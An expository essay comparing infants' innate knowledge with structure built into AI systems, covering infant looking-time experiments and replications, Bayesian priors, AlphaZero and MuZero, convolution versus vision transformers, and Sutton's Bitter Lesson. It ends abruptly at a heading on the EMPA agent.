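# Innate Structure and Learning from Experience in Artificial Systems: The Comparison with Infants

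## What infants start with and how structure is built into a machine

Innate structure is whatever a learner has before any experience of its own. Infants get it from evolution and from growth before birth. A machine's innate structure includes everything fixed before training begins, either by a designer or by an automatic search that the designer runs. Researchers who compare infants with machines want to know how much and what kind of innate structure a learner needs, and how far extra experience can make up for its absence.

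The question of what is innate reached artificial intelligence from philosophy, by way of developmental psychology. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, traces it from Plato and Aristotle through Locke and Descartes to the present-day debate, in which both sides argue from experiments. Nativists and empiricists agree that children learn a great deal and that they must start with something that lets them learn. Nativists hold that this starting state contains knowledge of particular domains, such as objects or number, while empiricists hold that it contains only general means of learning.

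Most current AI systems are neural networks, large arrays of simple units whose connection strengths, called weights, change a little at a time during training. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild points out that these networks begin with virtually no information about their tasks and train on vastly more data than any person meets, though he still takes them as a provisional model of human learning (*The New Associationism*, 2026). Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, observes in *What Babies Know* (2022) that infants and preschool children reach a commonsense understanding of their surroundings quickly, flexibly and from far less information. Some AI designers have concluded that they should copy the arrangement she proposes for infants, in which part of the system is fixed in advance and the rest is learned from data.

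### The argument from scarce experience

An infant who sees a ball roll behind a cushion and come out on the other side might conclude that the ball went on existing while it was hidden. But the same sight fits the conclusion that one ball ceased to exist and another appeared, or that balls persist behind cushions and not behind curtains. More sightings will rule out only some of these options, because a finite amount of experience always fits more than one generalisation. Infants nevertheless reach much the same conclusions as one another, early and after little exposure, so something in them must favour certain generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Whatever does this, in a child or in a machine, is called inductive bias.

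Nativists also argue that knowledge must be innate if it routinely appears before a child could have had the experiences needed to learn it. This is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which Noam Chomsky made famous by applying it to grammar.

The argument from scarce experience establishes that a bias exists, but not that the bias is about anything in particular. A preference for simple explanations would also narrow the options, as would a preference for regularities that hold across times and places, and neither is specific to objects such as balls. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (Marcus, 2022), Gary Marcus, a psychologist and self-described "card carrying nativist", argues only that at least one learning mechanism must be innate, since otherwise each mechanism would have to come from an earlier one without end. He thinks anyone who grants this is already a nativist, whether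 or not they believe in innate knowledge of particular domains. This definition is broad enough to include nearly all empiricists. Accepting his premise still leaves open whether the starting state contains knowledge of objects, agents or number.

The narrower claim has further support. Learning takes time and mistakes can be fatal, so Cain notes that we would expect natural selection to favour creatures that do not have to discover features of the world that matter for survival and have stayed constant throughout evolution. Susan Carey, another leading developmental psychologist, argues that abstract concepts such as cause cannot be built from sensations. The evidence on the other side includes the length of human childhood, which looks like time set aside for learning, and the range of environments in which people have managed to live. Empiricists from Locke to Jesse Prinz have also objected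 that nativists who accept learning posit two sources of knowledge when one might be enough. Cain replies that spiders spin webs without being taught and that the body is full of specialised organs, so a mind with no specialised parts would be the exception rather than the simple case.

None of this decides the matter. It does show what evidence would help, namely evidence about what very young infants actually expect.

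### Core knowledge and the drawbridge experiment

Spelke argues that infants start with core knowledge, a small set of early, inherited systems that each deal with one kind of thing. She describes six, which cover places, objects, number, the forms of living things, agents who act for goals, and social beings who share experiences. Carey counts three. On Spelke's account, the systems are ancient, and humans share some of them even with fish. They are also automatic and abstract. The object system, for example, represents bodies as cohesive, bounded, solid and persisting, and as moving only on contact. It represents little about what a particular object looks like. Young infants notice colours, textures and shapes, but they hardly use them to keep track of an object that has gone out of sight. Children learn the details, guided by the core systems. Later, in Spelke's view, language lets them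 combine concepts from different systems into new ones.

Infants cannot say what they understand about objects, so for a long time psychologists judged it by what infants did with their hands. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that before about nine months, infants do not search for a toy under a cloth, even when they can lift the cloth and can grasp the toy. He concluded that for a young infant, an object out of sight no longer exists. Critics suspected that the infants could perform each action but could not put the two together in order. To test this, the critics needed a task in which an infant only had to look.

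In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) tested whether infants understand that a hidden object still exists. Their method, violation of expectation, compares how long infants look at a possible event and at a matched impossible one, on the assumption that infants look longer at what is new or surprising. Twenty-one infants, about five and a half months old on average, first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees when it reached the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box still standing there. The experimenters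 created this illusion with a one-way mirror. As the screen touched the box, they switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of an identical stage with no box in the screen's path.

The infants had already watched the full swing until they were bored with it. An infant who had lost track of the box should therefore look longer at the possible event, because its shorter movement was new, while one who still took account of the box should look longer at the impossible event. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, on all three pairs of trials and whichever event came first. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's way, and the overall preference disappeared.

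Two years later, Renée Baillargeon extended the finding to younger infants. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987), she reports that infants of four and a half months looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7. With no box on the stage, the averages for the same two movements were 15.1 and 16.2 seconds. The infants of three and a half months showed no reliable difference as a group. Only those who had grown bored quickly with the moving screen looked longer at the impossible event, and Baillargeon divided the infants into quick and slow after seeing the pattern. She then repeated the experiment with 24 new infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box, and got the same split. The repetition makes the finding harder to dismiss, though half of those infants gave no sign of expecting the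 screen to stop.

Baillargeon left open whether these infants have innate knowledge of objects, because her results could not decide between two explanations. Infants might start life with a belief that objects persist, or with a learning mechanism that reaches this belief from a few relevant observations, such as seeing their own hands pass behind and in front of things. Other studies of young infants face the same difficulty. By three and a half months, an infant has spent hundreds of hours awake with its eyes open, so an ability that appears this early may still have been learned. Controlled rearing, in which an experimenter decides everything an animal sees from birth, can distinguish unlearned abilities from early learning in chicks, but nobody can do that with a child.

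Alison Gopnik and her colleagues hold that children start with theories of particular domains but soon replace them in the light of evidence, much as scientists do. The essay *Minimal nativism* (2016), which takes up an idea of Noah Goodman and Tomer Ullman, proposes even less innate structure. On this view, evolution supplies separate processing streams for certain kinds of input and powerful general learning, but no ready-made concepts. What looks like knowledge of objects in a four-month-old could then come from the organisation of the primate visual system and several months of seeing. Which theory is right matters to AI designers because it affects what they should build in.

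### Learning from the statistics of speech

Learning from experience also has a classic experiment. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants must find the word boundaries some other way. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport asked whether the pattern of syllables alone is enough.

They played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthesised speech in a flat, unbroken stream. It contained four nonsense words of three syllables each, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order. The only clue to the boundaries was the transitional probability, that is, how often one syllable follows another:

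P(y | x) = (number of times x is followed by y) / (number of times x occurs)

This probability was 1 inside a word, since "bi" always led to "da", and about one third across a boundary, since any of three other words could come next. The infants then heard some of the words and some "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. Part-words had also occurred in the stream, so the infants could not tell the two kinds apart just by recognizing sounds they had heard before. They listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to words for 6.77, which showed that they could distinguish them after two minutes of the stream. Words had also been more frequent than part-words, however, so the difference in frequency could have explained the result. In 1998 the same three researchers ruled this out with a stream in which the two were equally common.

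Empiricists can fairly claim this result, because the infant needs no prior knowledge of any language. But to count transitions, the infant must already hear the stream as syllables and must track adjacent syllables rather than, say, every fourth one. A learner without these biases would have an enormous number of statistics it could track and no reason to choose these. So even the standard case of learning from data has a part that is fixed in advance and a part that is fitted to the data.

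Gary Marcus and his colleagues proposed in 1999 that infants also work with variables, open slots that any syllable can fill. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to triplets on one pattern, such as "ga ti ti" (ABB), and then heard triplets of new syllables, some on the same pattern and some on another (ABA). In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Counting transitions between syllables could not have helped them, because they had not heard the test syllables before. Marcus argued that the simple neural networks of the time could not work with variables, and the experiment became standard evidence for those who wanted symbols built into machines.

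### Doubts about the infant evidence

That evidence has not held up well. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two patterns in 30 laboratories, with 650 infants between five and twelve months in the final analysis. Infants looked equally long at consistent and inconsistent triplets. The data favoured no effect over an effect by about 30 to 1, and the infants' age, their language background and the way of measuring attention made no difference. The new study used natural syllables instead of synthetic ones, and only 19 of its infants closely matched the original sample. But a Dutch group had already failed to find the effect with the original sounds, and if infants have a rule for any A and any B, it should survive a change of syllables. The null result removes a piece of evidence against networks without symbols as models of infants but, as Visser and colleagues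 correctly add, does not show that they are the right model.

ManyBabies is a consortium that repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first project confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults direct at babies, while the next three gave results that were null or ran against the prediction. One of those three retested the finding of a famous 2007 study that infants prefer a puppet-like character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and kept 567 for analysis. About 49% of those 567 preferred the helper, which is what would be expected by chance.

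The question is not quite settled. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports the original preference in somewhat older infants, but it used a different scene (a ball instead of a hill) and measured looking instead of reaching. Either change could matter. For now, the claim that six-month-olds favour helpers is too uncertain to base a machine's design on. None of these four projects tested object permanence, so the drawbridge result has been neither confirmed nor contradicted on this scale.

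A second worry is that longer looking is hard to interpret, a problem that testing more infants will not solve. McMillan and colleagues list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible causes of a long look, and concede that current tasks rarely tell them apart. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* calls the mental processes behind longer looking "hotly debated", with some explanations based on expectations about objects and agents and others on low-level features of the display. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) let six-month-olds grow used to an object and then either replaced it with a new one or covertly switched it. Looking time rose in both cases, so by itself it could not distinguish a violated expectation from novelty, but how often the infants looked towards another person did.

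The drawbridge result can be reinterpreted in this way, because the impossible event repeats the swing that the infants already know, and infants who have not finished taking in a display sometimes prefer what is familiar. The simplest version of this objection doesn't fit Baillargeon's control groups, in which infants with no box in view showed no preference for the full swing. A critic must also assume that the box made infants take in the display more slowly and so prolonged their preference for the familiar. That is possible, and the fifth ManyBabies project is now studying when infants shift from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. The original view is also an interpretation, though it needs fewer extra assumptions.

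Many developmental biologists would like to drop the word "innate", because every trait arises from genes and surroundings acting together, and the surroundings include the womb, its hormones and activity elsewhere in the brain. An experiment that withholds one kind of experience can show that a trait develops without it, but not that the trait needs no experience at all. The philosopher Paul Griffiths and his colleagues have argued that everyday talk of innateness conflates the ideas that a trait is fixed, that it is typical of the species, and that it is there for a purpose. Spelke avoids much of this dispute with a working definition, on which a system is innate if it is present and functional on an infant's first informative encounters with the things it represents. Her definition allows the environment to influence how the system grows, and she is willing to ask how that growth happens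 before birth.

Innate structure is easier to identify in a machine than in an infant, because an engineer knows when training began and can list what was already in place. The engineer can also remove one component and train the machine again to see what that component contributed, a kind of ablation that nobody can perform on a child.

### Fixed structure and fitted statistics

Bayes' rule gives the division an exact form. Write d for the data and h for a hypothesis. The learner starts with a prior P(h), a probability for each hypothesis before the data arrive. Each hypothesis also has a likelihood P(d | h), the probability it gives to the data that came. After seeing the data, the learner's probability for h should be

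P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration. To compare two hypotheses, divide one result by the other, and the sum cancels:

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

This line expresses the argument from scarce experience. If two generalisations fit the data equally well, the first bracket equals 1 and the priors alone determine which one the learner believes. A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities. The bias is stronger when a hypothesis starts at zero or the designer leaves it out, because its probability then stays at zero whatever the learner sees.

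In *How to Grow a Mind* (2011), Joshua Tenenbaum, Charles Kemp, Thomas Griffiths and Noah Goodman argued that people can learn so much from so little data because abstract knowledge supplies the hypotheses and the priors. To account for where that knowledge comes from, they used hierarchical Bayesian models, which have priors over priors, so that a learner can revise its general expectations along with its particular beliefs.

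An example with bags of marbles, which goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, shows how this works. Suppose that each bag holds black and white marbles, and call the proportion of black ones in a given bag θ. Someone draws one marble from a new bag, and it is black. How likely is the next one to be black? A convenient prior for θ is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. They behave like imaginary marbles, a black and b white, that the learner counts before the real ones. After n draws, of which k were black, the probability that the next is black is

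(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A learner with the prior Beta(1,1) treats every value of θ as equally likely. After one black marble, it estimates θ as (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 2/3. A learner with the prior Beta(0.1,0.1) puts most of the probability near θ = 0 and θ = 1, so it expects bags to be almost entirely of one colour, without knowing which. After one black marble, it estimates θ as (0.1 + 1) / (0.2 + 1), or about 0.92. The second learner draws a stronger conclusion from the same marble because of what it already believed about bags in general.

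The gap narrows with more draws from the same bag. After 20 marbles, 18 of them black, the two answers are 0.86 and 0.90. This is a small example of the case for scale, the view that enough data will make built-in structure unnecessary. But a learner this simple treats every bag as a new problem, so even a hundred thousand marbles from old bags don't help it when it opens another.

A hierarchical learner can apply what it learns from one bag to the next. Suppose it gives even odds to two beliefs about bags in general, Beta(1,1) and Beta(0.1,0.1), and then empties a bag of ten marbles that are all black. The probability of drawing ten black marbles is 1/11, or about 0.09, under Beta(1,1) and about 0.38 under Beta(0.1,0.1). That bag therefore shifts the odds by a little over 4 to 1 towards Beta(0.1,0.1), the belief that bags are nearly all one colour. Four such bags, each all black or all white,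 shift them by about 320 to 1. The learner's answer to the question about the new bag is 0.79 before it sees any earlier bags, halfway between the answers of the two simple learners. It rises to 0.87 after one single-colour bag and 0.92 after four. A bag with five marbles of each colour shifts the odds the other way, favouring Beta(1,1) by about 5 to 1.

The learner has now acquired from experience the same bias that made the second learner seem well prepared. It learned this quickly because every bag, whatever its colour, was evidence about bags in general. Tenenbaum and his colleagues call this the blessing of abstraction and apply it to children learning words. A toddler who has learned several names for things may notice that objects with the same name tend to share a shape, though not a colour. The toddler can then learn a lot about a new word from one example, as the learner did about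 a new bag from one marble.

This matters a good deal to the dispute between nativists and empiricists. A one-year-old's strong expectation about something need not have been there at birth, even if the child has seen very few examples of it. The expectation may come from experience of other things. Cain describes how Gopnik and her colleagues use this reasoning against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Nativists can point out that the hierarchical learner started with two candidate beliefs, a division of the world into bags, and the idea that colour was the thing to track. Higher levels move the built-in part upwards and make it more general, but they do not remove it.

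Neural networks are biased towards some generalisations over others, just as Bayesian models are, but nobody has written these biases down, and finding them usually takes an experiment. Rothschild notes that Bayesian models in practice need a complete list of hypotheses and a prior over them, while networks need no explicit list. He takes the success of networks as support for a modest version of the old associationist view that learning is gradual correction of error by one general mechanism, though he adds that this success depends on architectures far beyond anything the associationists imagined.

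### Where structure can sit

A designer who wants to give a machine a head start can put it in any of these places:

- The architecture, which is the plan of units, connections and operations. A plan with a separate slot for each object in a scene favours explanations in terms of objects before the network has seen a single one.
- The starting weights. They may be random, or they may come from an outer search or from earlier training on other data, in which case the network begins its new task with the results of someone else's learning.
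- The hypothesis space, the set of answers that the learner can represent at all.
- The objective or reward, the quantity that training lowers or raises. Two networks with the same wiring and the same data will learn different things if one of them has to predict the next image and the other has to win a game.
- The training data. Someone chooses what the machine sees, in what order and from what viewpoint, and a careful choice can do work that would otherwise fall to the architecture.
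- The way answers are read out. Piaget watched infants' hands and put object permanence at nine months, while Baillargeon watched their eyes and put it before four. A test of a machine can shift the verdict in the same way, with no change to what the machine has learned.

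## AlphaZero and image networks: what was built in and what could be removed

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself and beat a champion program at each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues wrote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate, with no knowledge of the games except their rules. If that description is right, AlphaZero is an excellent example for empiricists.

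### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the game's final result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead. It follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and the search has not yet tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and that estimate goes into the running average for every move along the line. During training, AlphaZero did this 800 times before each move. The moves that the search visits most are usually better than those the network would have picked alone, so the network can learn from the visit counts,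 converted into probabilities π.

AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result z. Training then adjusts the weights to lower

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over moves a. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) The quantity falls when v comes closer to the actual result and when p comes closer to the search's preferences. A better network improves the next search, which in turn gives the network better targets. No human games enter the loop.

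The loop needs many games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 specialised chips. A person who played ten games a day would finish about 219,000 in sixty years. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

### Marcus's inventory

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed the blank slate. He treats the abilities of any person, animal or machine as a function of four things:

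cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus then lists what DeepMind supplied to AlphaZero and to its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Programmers wrote the tree search, so the network never had to learn it. They also supplied the rules, the size and layout of the board, and convolutional layers, which suit patterns that recur in different places. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that exploited the symmetries of the Go board.

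Silver and colleagues hardly disagree with Marcus about what was built into AlphaZero. Their list of "domain knowledge" includes the rules, a network matched to the grid of the board, and smaller items such as a cut-off for overlong games. It leaves out tree search, presumably because they regard search as a general method rather than knowledge about chess. But domain knowledge and general methods both count as innate structure, so Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate.

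DeepMind's own changes partly show how much each built-in item mattered. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. AlphaZero did not, because chess lacks that symmetry (pawns only move forward), and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. The two programs differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the symmetry procedure, but the procedure was evidently not essential. When Silver and colleagues replaced a structured description of chess and shogi moves with a flat list, training became slightly slower and the final result was almost the same. They did not report a version without tree search or without convolution. Marcus writes that he would be "astonished" if a version without convolution or an equivalent learned as well in comparable time.

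Marcus supports his case with a 2015 DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, without built-in rules or tree search. He assumes that it could not have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaZero owes part of its strength to its extra structure. He also suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report the failure, but his inference about AlphaZero is plausible without that claim.

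The structure in AlphaZero is also far narrower than anything a child could be born with. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Marcus adds that a person can switch to a board of a different size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game from scratch.

For AI in general, he proposes a different set of innate machinery, drawn partly from Spelke's work on infants:

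- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between a type of thing and its individual instances
- the ability to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist
- a way to represent what an object can be used for
- contiguity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, the principle that a thing stays the same when it moves
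- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

Marcus later added time to his list. In a public debate in 2017, Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, said that none of the ten items needs to be innate. Marcus replies that LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution concluded that networks generalise better when more knowledge is built into them.

AlphaZero has translational invariance, which is on this list, and Marcus would count its search tree as a structured representation, but DeepMind gave it no general notion of objects or causes. Its success is evidence that some built-in structure helps, but provides little evidence about whether these ten items would. Marcus himself calls this positive argument the weaker half of his case, because nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

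### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game, the most obviously game-specific item in the inventory, to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. Two years later, DeepMind's MuZero replaced the rules in all three uses with a model it learned from play (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

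MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the board into an internal state, an array of numbers. The second takes a state and a proposed move and produces the next state. The third predicts move probabilities and an expected result from any state. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves, and nothing requires the internal state to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

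MuZero retained some built-in knowledge of the games. It was given the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it imagined, and it was told when the real game ended and who had won. Its input was still laid out as a board. For chess, the designers extended the input to the last 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly, a choice that required knowing the rules. MuZero also kept the convolutional network and the tree search.

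MuZero then learned 57 Atari games with the same method. Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and video games would need broader innate machinery than a system for either kind alone. MuZero counts against this, at least in part, because it kept the tree search used for board games but did not have the games' rules built in. It still needed a lot of experience. One version played 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, and reached a median score of 731% on a scale where human testers score 100%. The best earlier system with the same amount of play had reached 431%.

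Schrittwieser and colleagues also tried removing the search by training a similar network on the game Ms. Pacman with a standard method that does not look ahead. It learned much more slowly and ended with a far lower score, although the change of training objective may explain some of the difference. In the video games, the search helped mainly during training. Once trained, MuZero played Atari well even when it followed the network's first choice, while in Go a longer search made a much bigger difference.

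### Convolution in numbers

The convolutional layers in these programs come from image recognition, where they build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This is a strong assumption, since it greatly reduces the number of weights by using the same ones at every position instead of learning separate ones for each.

A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If a layer produces one output for each pixel, and every output can depend on every pixel, the layer needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If each output depends only on the 3-by-3 patch around its own pixel, the layer needs 784 × 9 = 7,056 weights, ignoring the edges. If every position must also use the same nine weights, the whole layer has only 9 weights and acts as a single pattern detector that slides across the image. Real networks use many detectors in each layer, but 32 of them need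 only 288 weights, compared with almost 20 million for 32 sets of outputs without these restrictions.

The first restriction is called locality and the second weight sharing. An unrestricted network that has learned to detect an ear in the top left corner must learn to detect it again in the bottom right, whereas a convolutional network learns it once. Mathematicians call the resulting property equivariance, and write it as

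f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is the image, f is the layer and g is a change such as a shift to the left. Shifting the image and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output. In Bayesian terms, convolution gives a prior probability of zero to every layer that treats the same patch differently in different places.

Such a strong bias can be wrong. Silver and colleagues point out that it suits Go, whose rules are the same all over the board, better than chess, where a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank. AlphaZero still mastered chess, presumably because other parts of the network could take account of where pieces were on the board.

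### The vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tested how well a network could process images without convolution. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in which each element of a sequence can draw on every other element through an operation called attention. They cut each image into square patches and fed these in like words in a sentence. Each patch had a position label that the network could adjust, but the labels initially contained no information about which patches were neighbours.

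Which design was more accurate depended on the amount of training data. Convolutional networks were more accurate than transformers when trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. On 9 million images from a larger collection, a transformer still did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but on 90 million it did better. With all 303 million, the largest transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. A very large convolutional network trained on the same images classified 87.54% correctly and used about four times as much computation. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Transformers have since become the dominant design in computer vision.

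The slogan overstates the result, though. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the trained network had given similar position labels to nearby patches and to patches in the same row or column. Some of the early attention units looked mainly at close neighbours, much as a convolutional layer must. The network had learned much of what convolution builds in, so the bias was sound, but with the extra images it did not have to be built in by hand. Every one of those images also came with a category label, a kind of help that infants rarely get.

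The transformer also kept weight sharing. It applies the same weights to every patch, which Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, call one key to its success. The main thing the Google team removed was locality, and they changed the rest of the design at the same time.

### Built-in symmetry at larger scale

The 2020 result suggests that networks with more built-in structure generally perform better than others when data are scarce, but worse once there are more data. Physics is a good place to test this because many of its symmetries are exact. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into the network, or can train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data, a method called data augmentation.

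In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer to predict how rigid objects move and collide. One was a standard network, and the other was a symmetric network, with symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in space built in. On small datasets the symmetric network did much better, but the standard network caught up when it was trained with data augmentation and went over the same data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network still had about half the error of the standard one at every amount of computation they tried, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

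It is unclear whether that lead would last. If the two fitted curves continued far beyond the data, they would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but the curves are uncertain enough that the gap could instead widen. The largest language models of the time used about 10²⁵ operations. Brehmer and colleagues also warn that the number of operations is an imperfect guide to training time, which could differ tenfold between two of their networks with the same count.

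A later study found that the advantage grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. In each case the error fell as a power of the computation C:

error ∝ C^(−γ)

The exponent γ was 0.14 for the network with no built-in rotational symmetry, 0.17 and 0.26 for two intermediate designs, and 0.40 for the one with the richest symmetric representation. Using ten times the computation therefore divides the error by about 1.4 in the first network and 2.5 in the last. Neither augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the exponent of the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave such symmetries for a network to learn, especially at scale.

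This is the most direct evidence against the pattern of 2020, but it comes from one task on university-scale hardware, and the four designs differ in more than their symmetry. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is a prominent example on the other side. It has no built-in rotational symmetry and relies on augmentation instead.

Augmentation is a way to build in knowledge, since someone has to know the symmetry to generate the copies. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over every orientation closed the gap in task performance. But when the training data cover only some orientations, a symmetric network automatically extends the symmetry to the others, while nothing in a plain network's design does so.

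In image recognition, recent designers have used symmetry to save computation. *Quick ViTs* builds reflections and quarter turns, the eight symmetries of a Go board, into the vision transformer. Its largest versions matched the standard accuracy on ImageNet with 40% fewer operations. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) built in mirror symmetry alone and roughly halved both the weights and the operations. These savings counter the common complaint that built-in structure makes networks harder to scale, but they don't show how such networks perform when trained on hundreds of millions of images, the scale at which the transformer overtook convolution.

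### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against built-in knowledge is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The argument of Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, can be set out in five steps:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so within slightly more than the length of a research project, far more of it becomes available.
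2. Building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and the knowledge gets in the way.
3. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows.
4. The contents of minds are endlessly complex, so no designer can write them down.
5. Designers should therefore build in only the methods by which a machine can make discoveries, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

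Sutton's evidence is historical. Massive search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. Statistical methods overtook speech recognisers built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things that designers should not build in. Places, objects and agents are on Spelke's list of core systems, so his advice is nearly the opposite of the advice to copy infants.

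AlphaZero supports the second and third steps well. Stockfish evaluated positions with features that chess experts had devised and refined over decades. AlphaZero beat it without any such features, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In a recent Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton recalled feeling "vindicated" by AlphaZero. MuZero strengthens the case because it showed that even the rules used in the search could be learned.

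Critics reply that search and learning need structure too. Marcus cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so a designer must choose some bias. Tree search, for instance, suits problems that break up into separate moves. Sutton does not deny this. In the podcast he says "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". But methods are hard to separate from knowledge. In his essay, Sutton approves of modern vision networks for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are symmetries, yet he also tells designers not to build symmetries in.

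The lesson is easier to defend as advice to keep removing built-in parts as computation allows. Read this way, it fits the history of AlphaZero and the vision transformer, and it is compatible with Marcus's inventory. The results on molecules still count against it, because the networks with more built-in symmetry showed no sign of levelling off. One possible reason is that rotational symmetry is an exact law, so a network never has to unlearn it, whereas an expert's sense of a good chess position is only approximate. Marcus would build in objects and Sutton would leave them out, but neither AlphaZero nor the vision transformer tests this disagreement, because choosing a chess move or labelling a photograph does not require keeping track of something that has gone out of sight.

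Another objection is that the first step concerns only computation, but learning also needs data. This hardly matters in chess, because anyone with the rules and enough computing power can generate as many games as they like. MuZero did not need the rules inside its search, but it still needed a game it could play millions of times. In most of the world, data can't be generated so freely. Sutton partly accepts this objection. He calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously with computation but depend on a finite internet. He thinks it is a mistake to make up the shortfall with synthetic data, and wants machines to learn continually from their own experience.

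Experience in the physical world is slow, however, and a baby ibex on a cliff, to take Marcus's example, could die if it had to learn its footing by falling. Sutton's argument is about which methods work best for a research field over decades, as computation becomes cheaper. A young animal has only a few months of its own experience to learn from, and Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge "always helps" over a short period.

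## Game-playing agents that are given objects in advance

Most people can learn a simple video game within minutes, without instructions, by moving about and seeing what happens. They have to find out what each thing on the screen does, so these games bear on the disagreement between Marcus and Sutton about objects in a way that chess and photographs do not. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that receives each screen as a list of objects and learns how they behave. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that must first find the objects among the pixels. The designers of both agents built in the assumption that a game consists of objects and left the agents to learn the details from experience.

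### What EMPA assumes and what it infers

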